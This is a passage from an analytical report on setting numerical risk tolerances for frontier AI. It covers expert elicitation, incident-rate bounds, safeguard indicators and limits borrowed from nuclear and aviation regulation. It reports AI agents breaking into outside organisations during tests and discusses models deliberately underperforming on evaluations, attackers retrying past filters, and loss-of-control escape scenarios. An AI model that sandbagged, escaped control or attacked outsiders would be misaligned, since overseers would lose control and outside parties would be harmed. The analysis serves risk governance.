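Roger also distrusts the agreement that narrow questions produce. If experts agree on every factor but disagree about the total, they must disagree about how the factors combine. Using a fixed formula then replaces their disagreement with the organiser's opinion about how to combine the factors.

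Jakub Krys, one of the cyber study's co-authors, replied that experts had told SaferAI that narrow questions were easier to reason about. He cited a textbook on elicitation, though the studies it relies on are decades old. He also worried that experts asked for a total would each imagine a different scenario, so nobody could tell whether they disagreed about the risk or about the question. And a total alone doesn't show where the risk comes from or which safeguard would reduce it most. But he conceded that the fixed factors were probably the models' biggest weakness, and he wasn't sure whether the benefit of narrow questions remains once the answers are multiplied together.

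Experts can be asked directly for the estimates that a tolerance requires. Halstead and Righetti (2025), in *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, asked a small group of experts about malware that spreads by itself. The median estimate of the chance of at least one worm attack causing $10 billion or more in damage in 2026 roughly tripled when the experts assumed that the AI ability in question was widely available. The median expected damage rose two- to fivefold, to tens of billions of dollars a year. The probability estimate could be compared with an exceedance bound, and the damage estimate with a cap on expected loss. However, the experts disagreed about which safeguards would help.

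Roger is probably right about the total, at least when a change in one factor of the formula can't change another. Krys has the better case on how to act on the total, because a company whose risk exceeds its tolerance needs to know which factor to reduce. Krys would like to use both approaches and correct one with the other. If the product came to $130 million and the experts' direct answers averaged $400 million, the company would know that the formula had left out something the experts considered important, and could ask them what it was. Until the company had an answer, it would be safer to compare the higher figure with the tolerance.

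### What an accident-free record can prove

A record of past use can sometimes replace part of the experts' guesswork. If a harmful event has probability *p* per year for each system in use, the chance that it never happens in *n* system-years is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which is close to e⁻ᵖⁿ when *p* is small. (Ten systems running for two years make 20 system-years.) This chance falls to 5% when *pn* is about 3. So if the event hasn't happened in *n* system-years, the 95% upper bound on *p* is about 3/*n*, because a higher *p* would have made such a record less than 5% likely.

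Twenty clean system-years therefore show only that the probability is below about 15% a year. Showing that it is below 1% takes 300 system-years, and a limit of 0.01% takes 30,000. The bound rises if events have occurred:

| Events in *n* system-years | Simple estimate of the yearly rate | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 3.0/*n* |
| 1 | 1/*n* | 4.7/*n* |
| 2 | 2/*n* | 6.3/*n* |
| 5 | 5/*n* | 10.5/*n* |

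The rule assumes that the system-years are independent and alike. A thousand copies of one model share its flaws, so running them for a year is much weaker evidence than running a thousand different systems. A record also loses much of its value when a more capable model replaces the old one, which now happens several times a year. Finally, the rule counts only the events that somebody noticed, so if investigators detect half of all events, the upper bound on the true rate doubles to 6/*n*.

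A developer can collect many test runs faster than many years of data. If an AI agent (a model that carries out tasks on a computer by itself) completes 1,000 test runs without attacking anything, the chance of an attack is below 0.3% per run, as long as the tests resemble real use. But if the developer then runs the agent a million times a year, up to 3,000 attacks a year would still be consistent with the test results.

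### Break-ins by developers' own agents

AI systems hacking outside organisations is one scenario that has now occurred. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking ability. Later that month, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three outside organisations in misconfigured tests going back to April, as Anadolu Agency reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). Anthropic disclosed a fourth hacking incident in September, according to Reuters' *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* (2026).

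The harm from these events is hard to measure in dollars. In one of Anthropic's cases, a malicious software package written by a model ran on 15 systems. Cleaning 15 systems costs little, so the break-in would look trivial under a product-form tolerance that counted only this cost. Most of the concern is about agents attacking outsiders whom nobody had told them to attack, and about what a more capable agent might do in the same situation. A scenario bound suits this concern better. It could cap the yearly probability that an agent run by the developer gains access, without permission, to an outside organisation's computers.

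The two companies disclosed five incidents in the first nine months of 2026, or 1.5 developer-years. That gives a simple estimate of 3.3 per developer per year, with a 95% lower bound of 1.3. The result depends on what counts as one incident. METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined in, but they were working together, so this counts as one break-in. Anthropic's first three breaches may also share a cause. If they count as one, the total falls to three and the lower bound to about 0.5 a year, which still means a chance of at least 40% of one or more break-ins per developer each year.

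Both companies came to attention because they had incidents, so their rate probably overstates the rate for a typical developer. Estimating an industry rate would require the same counts from Google, Meta and other developers, and how long each had been running such agents. Even without those data, a very low estimate would be hard to defend. If every developer had a 1% yearly chance of a break-in, the chance that two particular developers would both have one within nine months would be about 1 in 18,000. Even for any two out of ten developers, it would be about 1 in 400.

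These counts come from tests with particular models and set-up mistakes, and the companies have since changed their procedures. A developer could reasonably argue that its current rate is lower, but it would need new evidence to show this. By the rule above, three years without a break-in at one developer would only lower the upper bound to about one break-in a year. Running many tests in sealed copies of real networks would provide that evidence sooner.

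### From the estimate to the required safeguards

A developer can't hold a new round of expert elicitation every time it trains a model, but it can hold one round that covers a range of abilities and use the results to turn the tolerance into a rule about quantities it can measure every week. Campos and colleagues propose such rules. When a key risk indicator, such as a benchmark score, reaches a certain level, a key control indicator, which measures how well safeguards work, must reach a matching level.

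To find the matching level, the developer compares the risk without safeguards with the tolerance. Murray and colleagues suggest adding a factor to the model for the chance that an attacker gets unrestricted access to the AI's abilities. Suppose safeguards stop a certain share of attackers, and that those attackers go back to working without AI. The added damage then falls by the same share. With a tolerance of $100 million and invented estimates, the rule could look like this:

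| Benchmark score | Added damage without safeguards (average) | Attackers to stop | Added damage without safeguards (95th percentile) | Attackers to stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | $89.6 million | none | $250 million | 60% |
| 80% | $300 million | 67% | $1 billion | 90% |
| 95% | $1 billion | 90% | $5 billion | 98% |

The first row shows the model from the worked estimate. If the tolerance applies to the average, the developer can release the model without safeguards, but if it applies at the 95th percentile, safeguards have to stop 60% of attackers.

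Developers can't directly measure the share of attackers they stop, so the control indicator has to be a proxy too, and it is easy to choose a bad one. For example, the share of harmful requests a filter blocks overstates the share of attackers it stops, because attackers can try again. If a filter blocks 60% of harmful requests and each try is independent, 92% of attackers succeed within five tries. To stop 60% of attackers who try five times, the filter would have to block about 90% of tries. A better indicator might be the share of skilled testers who fail to get round the safeguards in a week. Even if 30 testers all fail, though, up to 10% of similar attackers might succeed.

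Errors in the risk indicator are more dangerous, because they affect every scenario at once. If evaluators don't draw out everything a model can do, or if the model deliberately performs badly on the test, all the estimates based on that benchmark will be too low. Murray and colleagues expect that if a risk model included the probability of this error, that probability would matter more than any other factor. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the AI model that scored 60% really belongs in the row for 80%. Its average added damage is then 80% of $89.6 million plus 20% of $300 million, or about $132 million, so the model no longer passes without safeguards.

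The rule also stops working when models reach the top of the benchmark, because two models that both score 100% could differ greatly in the damage they make possible. The developer needs a harder benchmark, and new expert estimates to go with it, before models reach that score.

### The incentive to estimate low

A developer loses money every week that a risk estimate keeps its finished model off the market, and it can lower the estimate without lying. If it reduces each of the worked estimate's four figures for attackers with AI by 10%, the expected loss falls from $129.6 million to $85 million, and the added damage from $89.6 million to $45 million. Experts disagree by far more than 10% about each of these figures, so nobody could call any single reduction unreasonable. The developer can also choose scenarios in which AI helps less, benchmarks on which its model does badly, or simulated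 experts instead of human ones.

The first remedy is to settle these choices before anyone tests the model. A tolerance should specify the scenarios, the benchmarks, the kind of expert, and the percentile at which the limit applies. This prevents the developer from influencing which questions the experts answer, although it can still influence their answers.

Someone other than the developer should also choose and pay the experts. A consultant who hopes for another contract next year has much the same incentive as the developer. A regulator could appoint the panel and charge the developer. This would introduce a smaller bias toward overestimating the risk, since a regulator gets more blame for a disaster than for a delay. Outside reviewers who receive a finished model tend to stay close to its figures. Murray and colleagues raise this concern about their own reviewers, and suggest having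 several experts build models separately before comparing them. Planting false figures, as SaferAI did with its reviewer, is a cheaper way to check that a reviewer has examined the model.

If a developer publishes every factor and the reasons for it, outsiders can find the ones that look too low. This is one of the best arguments for breaking the estimate into factors, even if Roger is right that the total is less accurate. For biological weapons and some cyberattacks, the details could help an attacker, so the developer might have to show them only to a small group of cleared reviewers.

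Finally, somebody should check past estimates against what happened. Nobody can check the probability of a catastrophe this way, but many of the factors that go into it can be tested within a year. Murray and colleagues hope to register predictions for uplift studies before the studies take place. One of their ransomware models predicts that once AI models can do all of BountyBench, attacks per gang will rise substantially, enough for security firms to notice. If they don't, the ransomware model needs revising. This test will be imperfect because criminals' tools and companies' defences are changing at the same time.

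Such checks should cover the ranges as well as the best guesses. When a tolerance applies at the 95th percentile, a developer can pass by running more tests and becoming more certain, which the rule is meant to encourage, or by claiming to be more certain than it is. If the true values keep falling outside the developer's 90% ranges more than a tenth of the time, a regulator could require it to make its future ranges wider.

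## Choosing between the two forms

A risk tolerance has to suit the harm it limits. In a 2025 report on an expert meeting convened by the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, Caputo and colleagues recommend numerical estimates unless the error bars are unacceptably large. In that case they would model scenarios or the sources of the risk, and if scenarios don't work either, they would rely on the AI system's capabilities. They don't say how large an error is unacceptable, and they call for criteria for choosing between numerical and descriptive methods.

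### Four questions

The answers to four questions can serve as such criteria:

1. Is there an accepted unit of harm?
2. Does the expected loss stay stable under reasonable assumptions about the tail?
3. Can observers agree whether the scenario occurred?
4. Can analysts estimate its probability to within about a factor of ten?

A unit counts as accepted if people who disagree about AI would still use it to compare two harms of the same kind, as banks and courts do with money. To check whether the expected loss is stable, the analyst calculates it with several plausible tails. If the model passes with some and fails with others, the result depends on a choice the evidence doesn't settle. Agreement between observers matters most for a limit on a described event. A trial with real and invented incidents will show whether they agree.

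The factor of ten is a rule of thumb, meaning that the highest estimate a well-informed person would defend is no more than about ten times the lowest. If the best estimate is in the middle of that range on a logarithmic scale, the highest is about 3.2 times the best. A developer that wants even the highest estimate to stay under a 1% limit then needs a best estimate of about 0.3%, which better safeguards might achieve. If the estimates span a factor of 10,000, the developer needs a best estimate of 0.01%, and whether the model passes depends mostly on how much the experts disagree. Caputo and colleagues call such a margin a safety buffer and want it to be larger where measurement is worse and where the risk is more severe.

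The answers point to a form as follows:

| Accepted unit? | Stable expected loss? | Observers agree? | Probability within a factor of ten? | Form |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Not essential | Yes | Product |
| Yes | No | Not essential | Yes | Exceedance bound |
| No | Can't calculate it | Yes | Yes | Scenario bound |
| No | Can't calculate it | No | Any answer | None |
| Any answer | Any answer | Any answer | No | None that can decide alone |

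For expected harm, the last question is how often the harmful events happen, and for an exceedance bound it is how likely the harm is to reach the stated size. If no form fits, the company needs rules it can apply without a risk estimate, such as a ban on a practice, a compulsory safeguard or a capability threshold.

### Four cases

A limit on expected harm per year suits AI-assisted payment fraud, because the harm is measured in money and most losses are small and frequent. Suppose criminals use a company's models for 200,000 frauds a year that cost $1,500 each on average, and for another 20 that cost $5 million each. The expected loss is $400 million. If there were really twice as many large frauds, it would be $500 million, only 25% more. Banks also record enough fraud to estimate its frequency, although somebody still has to work out how much of it AI adds. A bound on the probability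 of a fraud scenario would be useless here, because at least one fraud is certain every year.

Caputo and colleagues think that cybersecurity in general suits numerical estimates because its methods are well developed and incident reports provide a baseline. They also expect AI to cause minor harms before major ones, because attackers will exploit weak systems before well-defended ones. But Touzet and colleagues cite a 2020 review that found a serious lack of data on rare, expensive attacks, partly because many organisations don't disclose them. Attackers also adapt to defences, so past attacks are a poor guide to future ones. Expected harm per year is therefore a better choice for fraud than for attacks on power grids, where a bound on the probability of exceeding a given loss depends less on the size of the largest losses.

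**An engineered pathogen.** Deaths are an accepted unit of harm for a pathogen, but the expected number is very unstable. Suppose that each year there is a 0.1% chance that someone releases an engineered pathogen, and that deaths follow the distribution used earlier for epidemics, from 1,000 to 8 billion. The model then causes about 3 expected deaths a year with an exponent of 1.5, and about 1,400 with an exponent of 0.6. Whether the model meets a cap of 100 expected deaths a year therefore depends on an exponent that nobody knows.

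The chance of an outbreak with at least 10,000 deaths varies much less than the expected deaths do, from about 0.003% to 0.025% a year, so an exceedance bound at that size is a better choice. But the chance of at least a million deaths varies by a factor of 500 between the same two exponents, about as much as the expected deaths do, so any bound on outbreaks that large is only a rough guide.

Probably no one can estimate the chance of a release to within a factor of ten, because there is no record of such attacks to count. If experts can't, the decision shouldn't rest on an exceedance bound alone, even a well-chosen one.

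**Loss of control.** An AI system that escapes its developer's control might run unnoticed for two days or permanently take power from humanity. Caputo and colleagues say the severity is hard to estimate because the possible outcomes vary so much. But observers could agree on whether a model had run for more than a day on computers its developer couldn't remove it from, so a bound on the probability of that scenario is possible.

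The probability is the harder part. Some early events have happened often enough for their rate to be estimated. The five break-ins that OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed in 2026 are consistent with a rate of 1.3 to 7 a year for each developer, a range of less than tenfold. Nobody has comparable evidence about permanent loss of control. Touzet and colleagues point out that developers can't test for it directly, and that it is very difficult to tell which observations of a model would indicate its probability. If one expert estimated 10% and another 0.01%, no available experiment would resolve the disagreement. A scenario bound therefore suits the early events, but permanent loss of control needs a different kind of rule.

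**Slow manipulation of public opinion.** Neither form suits this harm. It has no accepted unit of measurement, it does not happen on a particular day, and observers could disagree about whether an AI system had manipulated voters or persuaded them. Caputo and colleagues write that damage to the information environment seems "inherently qualitative".

A company can still set a scenario bound on a specific event, such as a covert campaign that uses its models to run 10,000 fake accounts in the month before a national election. That would cover only a small part of the harm from manipulation, and the company shouldn't present it as a limit on the whole. For the rest, it could prohibit particular practices, such as training a model to favour a political party without telling users. Capability thresholds are unlikely to cover the remaining harm. Ziosi and colleagues consider them poorly suited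 to risks that a model's test performance doesn't reveal, such as risks to fundamental rights, and mention proposals to involve the public in deciding what is acceptable.

### What a scenario bound leaves unsolved

A scenario bound removes the need to estimate severity, but the probability of a given event is as hard to estimate as before. How much this helps depends on how much of the uncertainty is in the severity. In the invented cyberattack estimate, four factors were each uncertain by a factor of about 1.6. If their errors are independent, the expected loss has a 90% chance of being within a factor of 2.6 of its median. Leaving out the damage estimate narrows that range only to a factor of 2.3.

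If the damage were uncertain by a factor of 100, leaving it out would reduce the overall uncertainty from a factor of more than 100 to the same 2.3. A scenario bound is therefore most useful when people know roughly how likely an event is but not how bad it would be. They know neither for permanent loss of control. Campos and colleagues concede that current methods can't rigorously show that a given level of safeguards keeps risk within a tolerance, which is as much of a problem for their infrastructure scenario as for the product of probability and damage.

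One drawback of removing severity is that the company can't add or compare harms across scenarios. Suppose it can afford to halve either a 4% yearly chance of an attack on infrastructure or a 0.4% yearly chance that a model escapes. The first option would prevent ten times as many events on average, but an escape might be a hundred times as bad. If both risks are already within their bounds, the company can't use the bounds to choose between the two options.

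Koessler and colleagues say one of the main benefits of a risk tolerance is that it helps a company use safety resources consistently, since the company can measure cyber and biological risks in the same unit and set the same limit for both. They add that a company could get this benefit from risk estimates alone. With or without a tolerance, it needs a common unit, which a set of scenario bounds doesn't provide.

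Safeguards that reduce the damage from an event but not its probability also don't count toward a probability bound. Imagine an 8% chance per year of an attack that cuts off a region's electricity for five days, at a cost of $100 million a day. The expected loss is $40 million a year. The developer could pay for monitoring that reduces the chance of an attack to 6%, which would lower the expected loss to $30 million. For the same money, it could help utilities prepare to restore power in two days, which would lower the expected loss to $16 million. The preparation reduces the expected loss more, but only the monitoring would help the developer meet a bound on the probability of outages lasting 24 hours or longer.

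A second, stricter bound on outages of more than three days would give some credit for the preparation, because a two-day outage wouldn't count towards it. For the same reason, a limit on deaths from a pathogen is better than a limit on releases. A stockpile of vaccines could prevent most deaths without making a release less likely.

A scenario bound also doesn't distinguish between an event that barely meets the description and one that is far worse. Banks have a similar problem with value-at-risk, a standard measure of possible losses. As Touzet and colleagues explain, a one-day 95% value-at-risk of $1 million means a bank has a 95% chance of losing no more than $1 million that day. It doesn't show how much the bank could lose on the worst 5% of days, so banks also use the average loss on those days. An AI developer could add a similar average to an exceedance bound, although a heavy tail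 would make the average unstable. This wouldn't work for a scenario bound on a harm that has no unit, because there would be nothing to average.

### Giving similar scenarios the same bound

A company could try to make its scenario bounds comparable by grouping scenarios of similar severity and giving every scenario in a group the same bound. This doesn't require a common unit of harm, and it exposes obvious inconsistencies. If the company allowed a 1% chance of a poisoned water supply but only a 0.01% chance of an equally deadly chemical leak, it would have to explain the difference or remove it.

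The same probability bound is stricter for a broad scenario, such as an attack on any essential service, than for a narrow one, such as an attack on a chemical plant. It is better to set one bound for the whole group of scenarios, for example by allowing at most a 0.2% chance per year that any of them occurs. This also lets the company reduce whichever risk is cheapest to reduce, whereas separate bounds might force it to spend heavily on one scenario and give it no credit for an easy improvement to another.

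Grouping scenarios by gravity still requires judging how severe they are. If a group covers harms considered about as bad as 1,000 to 100,000 deaths, one event in it could be a hundred times as bad as another. The company can make the groups narrower, but people who can agree on the severity of every harm to within a factor of ten have almost agreed on a common unit of harm. They could instead multiply probability by severity to get a rough expected harm, which would also let them compare groups.

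The evidence may also be better for some scenarios than for others. The UK government's AI Security Institute and the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, convened a discussion of thresholds at the AI Action Summit in Paris in February 2025. The OECD's *Insights from the AI Action Summit* reports warnings against applying one standard to every domain when the evidence differs. For example, cybercrime is an established problem, while the risks of AI systems acting autonomously are newer.

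When some risks are more uncertain than others, that is a reason to vary the safety buffer rather than the bound. Suppose the bound is 0.1% a year for both cyberattacks and autonomous AI, and the highest reasonable estimate is 1.5 times the best estimate for cyberattacks and three times the best estimate for autonomous AI. The best estimate then has to be below 0.067% for cyberattacks and below 0.033% for autonomous AI to keep the highest estimate within the bound. The company accepts the same risk in both cases but requires a wider margin for autonomous AI because it knows less about it.

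Limiting the total probability of the events in a group is therefore a useful fix when a company can rank harms but can't measure them. It makes the bounds within a group roughly consistent. It doesn't show how many events in one group are as bad as a single event in another, and the company still gets no credit for reducing the damage an event would cause.

### Is the scenario bound a temporary substitute?

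Campos and colleagues treat the choice mainly as a matter of timing. They would use probability bounds on scenarios while full quantification is too difficult, and expected harm later. Caputo and colleagues share some of the hope for better quantification. They call for research on how to quantify harms such as loss of control, and want to extend numerical estimates to other domains as measurement improves. But if damage to the information environment or to fundamental rights is inherently qualitative, better measurement won't produce an acceptable number.

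The four cases suggest that the choice depends more on the type of harm than on the date. A developer can already estimate expected harm per year for payment fraud, but may never be able to do so for manipulation. Loss of control fits Campos and colleagues' view best, since research could at least narrow the range of probabilities.

Some participants in the Paris discussion doubted that AI should copy aviation and nuclear power. They pointed out that frontier AI is new and constantly changing, that there is little data on past incidents, and that a general-purpose system could do harm in too many ways to estimate easily. Others replied that nuclear power was also new when people began discussing thresholds for it.

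The history of nuclear power partly supports that reply. Touzet and colleagues describe a 1975 study as the first to apply probabilistic methods systematically to reactor accidents. Four years later, a combination of equipment failures and human errors caused the accident at Three Mile Island. Older methods had struggled to predict such sequences, but the new ones were well suited to modeling them. So estimates can be useful before an industry has a long record of disasters. But a reactor has one purpose and a design that its engineers understand, whereas the same language model can help with school essays and malware. It is still difficult to foresee every use of a model, and this is a stronger objection to a single limit on everything a model might do than to a limit on one kind of fraud.

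The participants also warned that a numerical threshold can hide the value judgments behind it. Somebody has to decide that a 0.1% chance of a disaster is acceptable, and the precision of the number can make that decision look like a measurement. This problem applies equally to limits on expected harm and to probability bounds on scenarios. It is a reason to publish the argument for a limit along with the limit.

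### Should the estimate decide or inform?

Campos and colleagues want a strict rule that a developer that can't reach the level of safeguards its tolerance requires must pause development until it can. Koessler and colleagues think risk estimates are too unreliable for this. When deriving capability thresholds from a tolerance, they would also consider expert judgment and principles of safe design, such as having several independent safeguards. A company might even keep a threshold that seems to allow too much risk, because the capability has large benefits or because there are good reasons to distrust the estimate. They would give risk estimates more weight as the estimates become more reliable.

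Their caution is reasonable, but a company that may overrule an estimate will be tempted to do so whenever acting on it would be expensive. Koessler and colleagues suggest consequences that stop short of an automatic ban. Exceeding the tolerance could oblige the company to notify its board or a regulator, which might have the power to veto the release. It could also trigger further tests, including some by outsiders. An estimate that only informs a decision can still have an effect if the company can't skip these steps.

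Developers' incentive to estimate low is a reason to treat high and low estimates differently. When a developer's own estimate exceeds the tolerance, the true risk is probably too high, and the developer should not release the model. An estimate within the tolerance shouldn't be enough to approve a release without other evidence, such as tests of the safeguards. This rule would make a low estimate even more valuable to the developer, so it would work only if someone other than the developer chose the experts.

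Touzet and colleagues argue that some harms from AI are so severe that their probability must be zero, and that regulators should require deterministic proof of safety against them. They reviewed nuclear power, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarine operations, and found that all five combine probabilities with deterministic requirements, which a system must meet however unlikely the danger is. For example, an airliner must be able to climb after an engine fails at the most critical point of take-off. The US Navy's submarine safety programme, SUBSAFE, certifies submarines on evidence that people can verify. It doesn't use probabilistic risk assessments for certification because nobody can verify them.

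Touzet and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can provide such proof for current models. Nuclear engineers can choose a limited set of accidents and show that a reactor would withstand them. A general-purpose model could behave in too many ways to list, and it may get around a rule that its developers thought was safe. Touzet and colleagues therefore call for research into AI systems that developers could prove safe. Taken literally, their requirement would rule out any model that might cause one of these harms until that research succeeds. Even then, a proof would hold only under its assumptions, just as an airliner that can climb on one engine can still crash if both fail.

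A weaker requirement is possible now, because a developer can often prove more about a model's surroundings than about the model. It could ban connections between outside networks and the computers running an untested model, and require two people to approve any transfer of the model's files. Inspectors could check both without estimating a probability. For permanent loss of control, such requirements are a better basis for a decision than a probability bound that nobody can check to within a factor of ten, although they would protect only against escape routes that somebody had thought of.

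## Setting the number and justifying it

No calculation can show how much risk is acceptable. According to Koessler and colleagues, regulators setting a limit have mainly used three methods: looking at the risks people already accept, copying limits from other industries, and weighing costs against benefits. These methods can produce very different limits. For a disaster that kills a million people, a cost-benefit calculation can allow a probability ten trillion times higher than a rule copied from nuclear power.

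### Individual and societal risk

Many regulators limit individual risk and societal risk separately. Individual risk is the chance that a particular person dies from an activity in a given year. In the British nuclear industry, a yearly risk of death to a member of the public is "unacceptable" above 10⁻⁴ and "broadly acceptable" below 10⁻⁶. Societal risk is the chance that a single event kills many people, and regulators often limit it with a line on an F-N diagram.

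Limits on individual risk work well for a factory or a reactor with a few thousand neighbours. If 5,000 people each face a one-in-a-million risk of death per year, one of them will die every 200 years on average. An AI system sold worldwide could expose 8 billion people, and the same individual risk would then mean an average of 8,000 deaths a year.

An individual limit also doesn't distinguish between people dying separately and dying together. A one-in-a-million yearly chance of human extinction gives each person a one-in-a-million chance of dying from it each year, which is on the edge of "broadly acceptable" on the British scale. Anyone setting a tolerance for AI therefore needs a societal limit as well.

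### Risks that people already accept

Driving is the usual example of a risk people accept. *Evaluation of Risk Acceptance Criteria for Transporting Hazardous Materials* (Ehrhart, Brooks and colleagues, 2020) puts the yearly risk of death from road travel at 7.7 × 10⁻⁵, or about 1 in 13,000. The engineer Chauncey Starr concluded in 1969 that the public accepts about 1,000 times as much risk from activities it chooses as from those imposed on it. Dividing the road figure by 1,000 gives a yearly limit of 7.7 × 10⁻⁸ for an involuntary risk, which would still allow about 600 deaths a year worldwide.

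The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission also based its safety goals on everyday risks. The chance that a reactor accident promptly kills an average person living nearby should be at most 0.1% of that person's chance of dying in other accidents. When the commission adopted the goal in the 1980s, accidents killed about 5 in 10,000 Americans a year, which made the limit 5 × 10⁻⁷ a year. Hardly anybody would notice if one technology raised the accidental death rate by 0.1%, but a thousand such technologies would double it.

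The main objection to this method is that people may put up with a risk without finding it acceptable. Somebody who drives to work on a dangerous road may have no other way to get there. When the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff and his colleagues asked people directly in 1978, the respondents wanted most of the activities in the study to be safer.

The method is even weaker for AI. Hundreds of millions of people use chatbots, but few have any idea how likely the underlying models are to contribute to a disaster, so their use doesn't show that they accept that risk. Users also can't accept it on behalf of people who have never used a chatbot.

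### Limits copied from other industries

Most regulators appear to have borrowed their limits from other industries or countries. Authors who write about AI often borrow aviation's limit of one catastrophic failure per billion flight-hours. FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024) applies this limit to each catastrophic failure condition, meaning each kind of failure that would kill two or more people, usually with the loss of the aircraft. These authors often quote the limit as if it applied to a whole aircraft, and they usually cite the 1988 guidance that the 2024 document replaced.

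According to the International Federation of Airworthiness, the limit of 10⁻⁹ per flight-hour came from an original aim of less than one accident per 10 million flight-hours from all of an aircraft's systems together. A typical large aircraft was assumed to have 100 failure conditions that could cause a fatal accident, and dividing 10⁻⁷ equally among them gives 10⁻⁹ each. The figure of one failure per 114,155 aircraft-years in Campos et al. and Murray et al. therefore describes a single failure condition. The limit for all 100 together is one per 1,142 aircraft-years, which excludes accidents that don't begin with a system failure, such as those caused by pilot error.

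Besides setting a numerical limit, the FAA requires that no single failure cause a catastrophe, with very narrow exceptions. It considers meeting the limit "some, but not necessarily sufficient, evidence" of safety. It also allows a calculated probability of up to three times the limit, because it treats 10⁻⁹ as an order of magnitude.

Limits in other industries cover very different things:

| Industry | What the limit covers | Limit |
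|---|---|---|
| US airliners | Each catastrophic failure condition | About 10⁻⁹ per flight-hour |
| British nuclear plants | Death of a member of the public | Unacceptable above 10⁻⁴ a year, broadly acceptable below 10⁻⁶ |
| US nuclear plants | Prompt death of an average person nearby | 5 × 10⁻⁷ a year |
| US nuclear plants | Damage to the reactor core | 10⁻⁴ per reactor-year |
| US nuclear plants | Large release of radioactivity | 10⁻⁶ per reactor-year |
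| French nuclear plants | Damage to the reactor core | 10⁻⁵ per reactor-year |

Specialists disagree about how binding some of these limits are. Behrens and Özcan, in *Establishing AI Risk Thresholds*, describe the American limit on core damage as something operators must show they meet. Ehrhart and colleagues call it an objective and contrast it with the stricter limit in France and Finland, which is a legal requirement. An AI developer that borrows one of these limits should check whether the regulator that set it would shut down a plant for exceeding it.

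The limit on core damage also applies to an event that comes before the harm it is meant to prevent. A damaged core can stay inside its containment building, so the public may not be exposed to radiation. A company that copied 10⁻⁴ as its limit for an AI disaster would be using a figure that nuclear regulators chose for something much less serious.

Regulators agree far more about individual risk than about large accidents. Many use a figure of one in a million per year for an individual's risk of death, though their agreement is weak evidence that the number is right if they copied it from one another. For an accident that kills 1,000 people, Koessler and colleagues, citing a survey by Ehrhart and colleagues, report acceptable frequencies ranging from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻¹¹ per year. The 10⁻⁶ figure is a British limit for transporting dangerous substances, and the 10⁻¹¹ figure is a Swiss limit for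 fixed installations and tunnels. The Swiss authorities class any frequency above 10⁻⁹ as unacceptable, and that threshold is a thousandth of the British limit.

A developer that can choose which regulator to copy can choose almost any number. It should at least explain why its system resembles the activity the regulator oversees in the number of people exposed, the benefits they receive and the alternatives available. The American nuclear regulator, for instance, compared the risks of nuclear power with those of coal, the main competing way to generate electricity. Nobody has found a similarly close competitor for a general-purpose AI model.

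### As low as reasonably practicable

The two British numbers are far apart. An operator whose risk falls between them must make it "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP), which means reducing it until the cost of going further would be "grossly disproportionate" to the benefit.

Suppose an AI model's risk is in the middle band, and stricter identity checks on its users would prevent two expected deaths a year at a cost of $50 million. At $13.7 million per death, the checks are worth $27.4 million. They would fail an ordinary cost-benefit test, but a cost of 1.8 times the benefit isn't grossly disproportionate, so the developer would have to introduce them. If they cost $2 billion, or 73 times the benefit, the developer could probably refuse.

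This rule partly answers Kaplan and Garrick's objection to fixed limits, because a developer whose risk is already below the upper limit must still adopt cheap improvements. Ehrhart and colleagues also see practical advantages: applicants know which proposals are too dangerous to be worth submitting, and activities with very little risk avoid needless requirements.

The rule also gives the people who apply it a lot of discretion. Behrens and Özcan point out that nuclear inspectors in Britain have to judge each plant separately. With AI, the largest cost of a safeguard is often delay. A developer with revenue of $50 billion a year could claim that two weeks of extra testing costs $1.9 billion and argue that almost no test is worth that much. But most of this is a loss to the company and not to society, because customers can use an older model or a competitor's in the meantime. The tolerance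 should therefore specify which costs count.

### Weighing costs against benefits

Few regulators appear to have derived a limit systematically from costs and benefits, but maritime regulators have. They calculated airline revenue per death caused by aviation, treating revenue as a measure of benefit, and applied the same ratio to ships. Koessler and colleagues warn that company revenue would be a poor measure of AI's benefits because it may miss some, such as scientific advances.

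Suppose an AI system brings the world $100 billion of benefit a year, and its only serious danger is a disaster that kills a million people. If each death is valued at a round $10 million, the disaster would cost $10 trillion. The benefit exceeds the expected harm if the yearly probability of the disaster is below 1% ($100 billion ÷ $10 trillion).

The Dutch rule for nuclear accidents allows an accident with a million deaths only once in 10¹⁵ years. That is stricter by 13 orders of magnitude, and we can work out where the difference comes from. A large reactor produces electricity worth perhaps $500 million a year. The rule allows it one accident with ten deaths every 100,000 years, which comes to $1,000 of expected harm a year.

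| Source of the difference | Factor |
|---|---|
| The AI system's benefit is larger than the reactor's ($100 billion against $500 million) | 200 |
| The Dutch rule keeps expected harm far below the benefit ($1,000 against $500 million) | 500,000 |
| The Dutch rule is stricter about larger accidents | 100,000 |
| All three multiplied together | 10¹³ |

Aversion to large accidents thus explains only five of the 13 orders of magnitude. Most of the rest arises because the Dutch rule allows very little expected harm even from an accident with ten deaths.

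One reason to require this is that 1% is only the break-even point, where the world is no better off with the AI system than without it. If a $5 billion safeguard would halve the probability and so prevent $50 billion of expected harm, accepting the full 1% would be foolish. The benefit may also be smaller than it looks, because without the reactor people would get most of their electricity from somewhere else, and without this AI system they might use a safer one.

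Another reason is consent. On average, each of the world's 8 billion people would gain $12.50 a year from the system and face a 1-in-800,000 chance of dying in the disaster. That is only slightly above the individual risk that British nuclear regulators call broadly acceptable. But if one billion users received the whole benefit, they would gain $100 each, while the other seven billion people would take the same risk and gain nothing. A cost-benefit calculation requires only that the winners *could* compensate the losers, but they cannot compensate people who die.

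The Dutch rule is costly too, because it means giving up $100 billion a year. At $10 million per life, that is as valuable as saving 10,000 people each year. A limit of 10⁻¹⁵ would sacrifice this to prevent one expected death every billion years. Neither extreme is a sensible tolerance for this system, and where to set it between them depends mostly on how much weight to give to consent and to the size of the disaster.

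Ehrhart and colleagues rejected the cost-benefit method for natural gas on railways because it requires a price on human life and because a change in economic conditions could make an approved activity unacceptable. With AI, economic changes could easily make an unacceptable risk acceptable, since each increase in a model's commercial value would justify a higher probability of disaster. A company can prevent this by fixing the benefit estimate for several years at a time.

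### Economic growth against extinction

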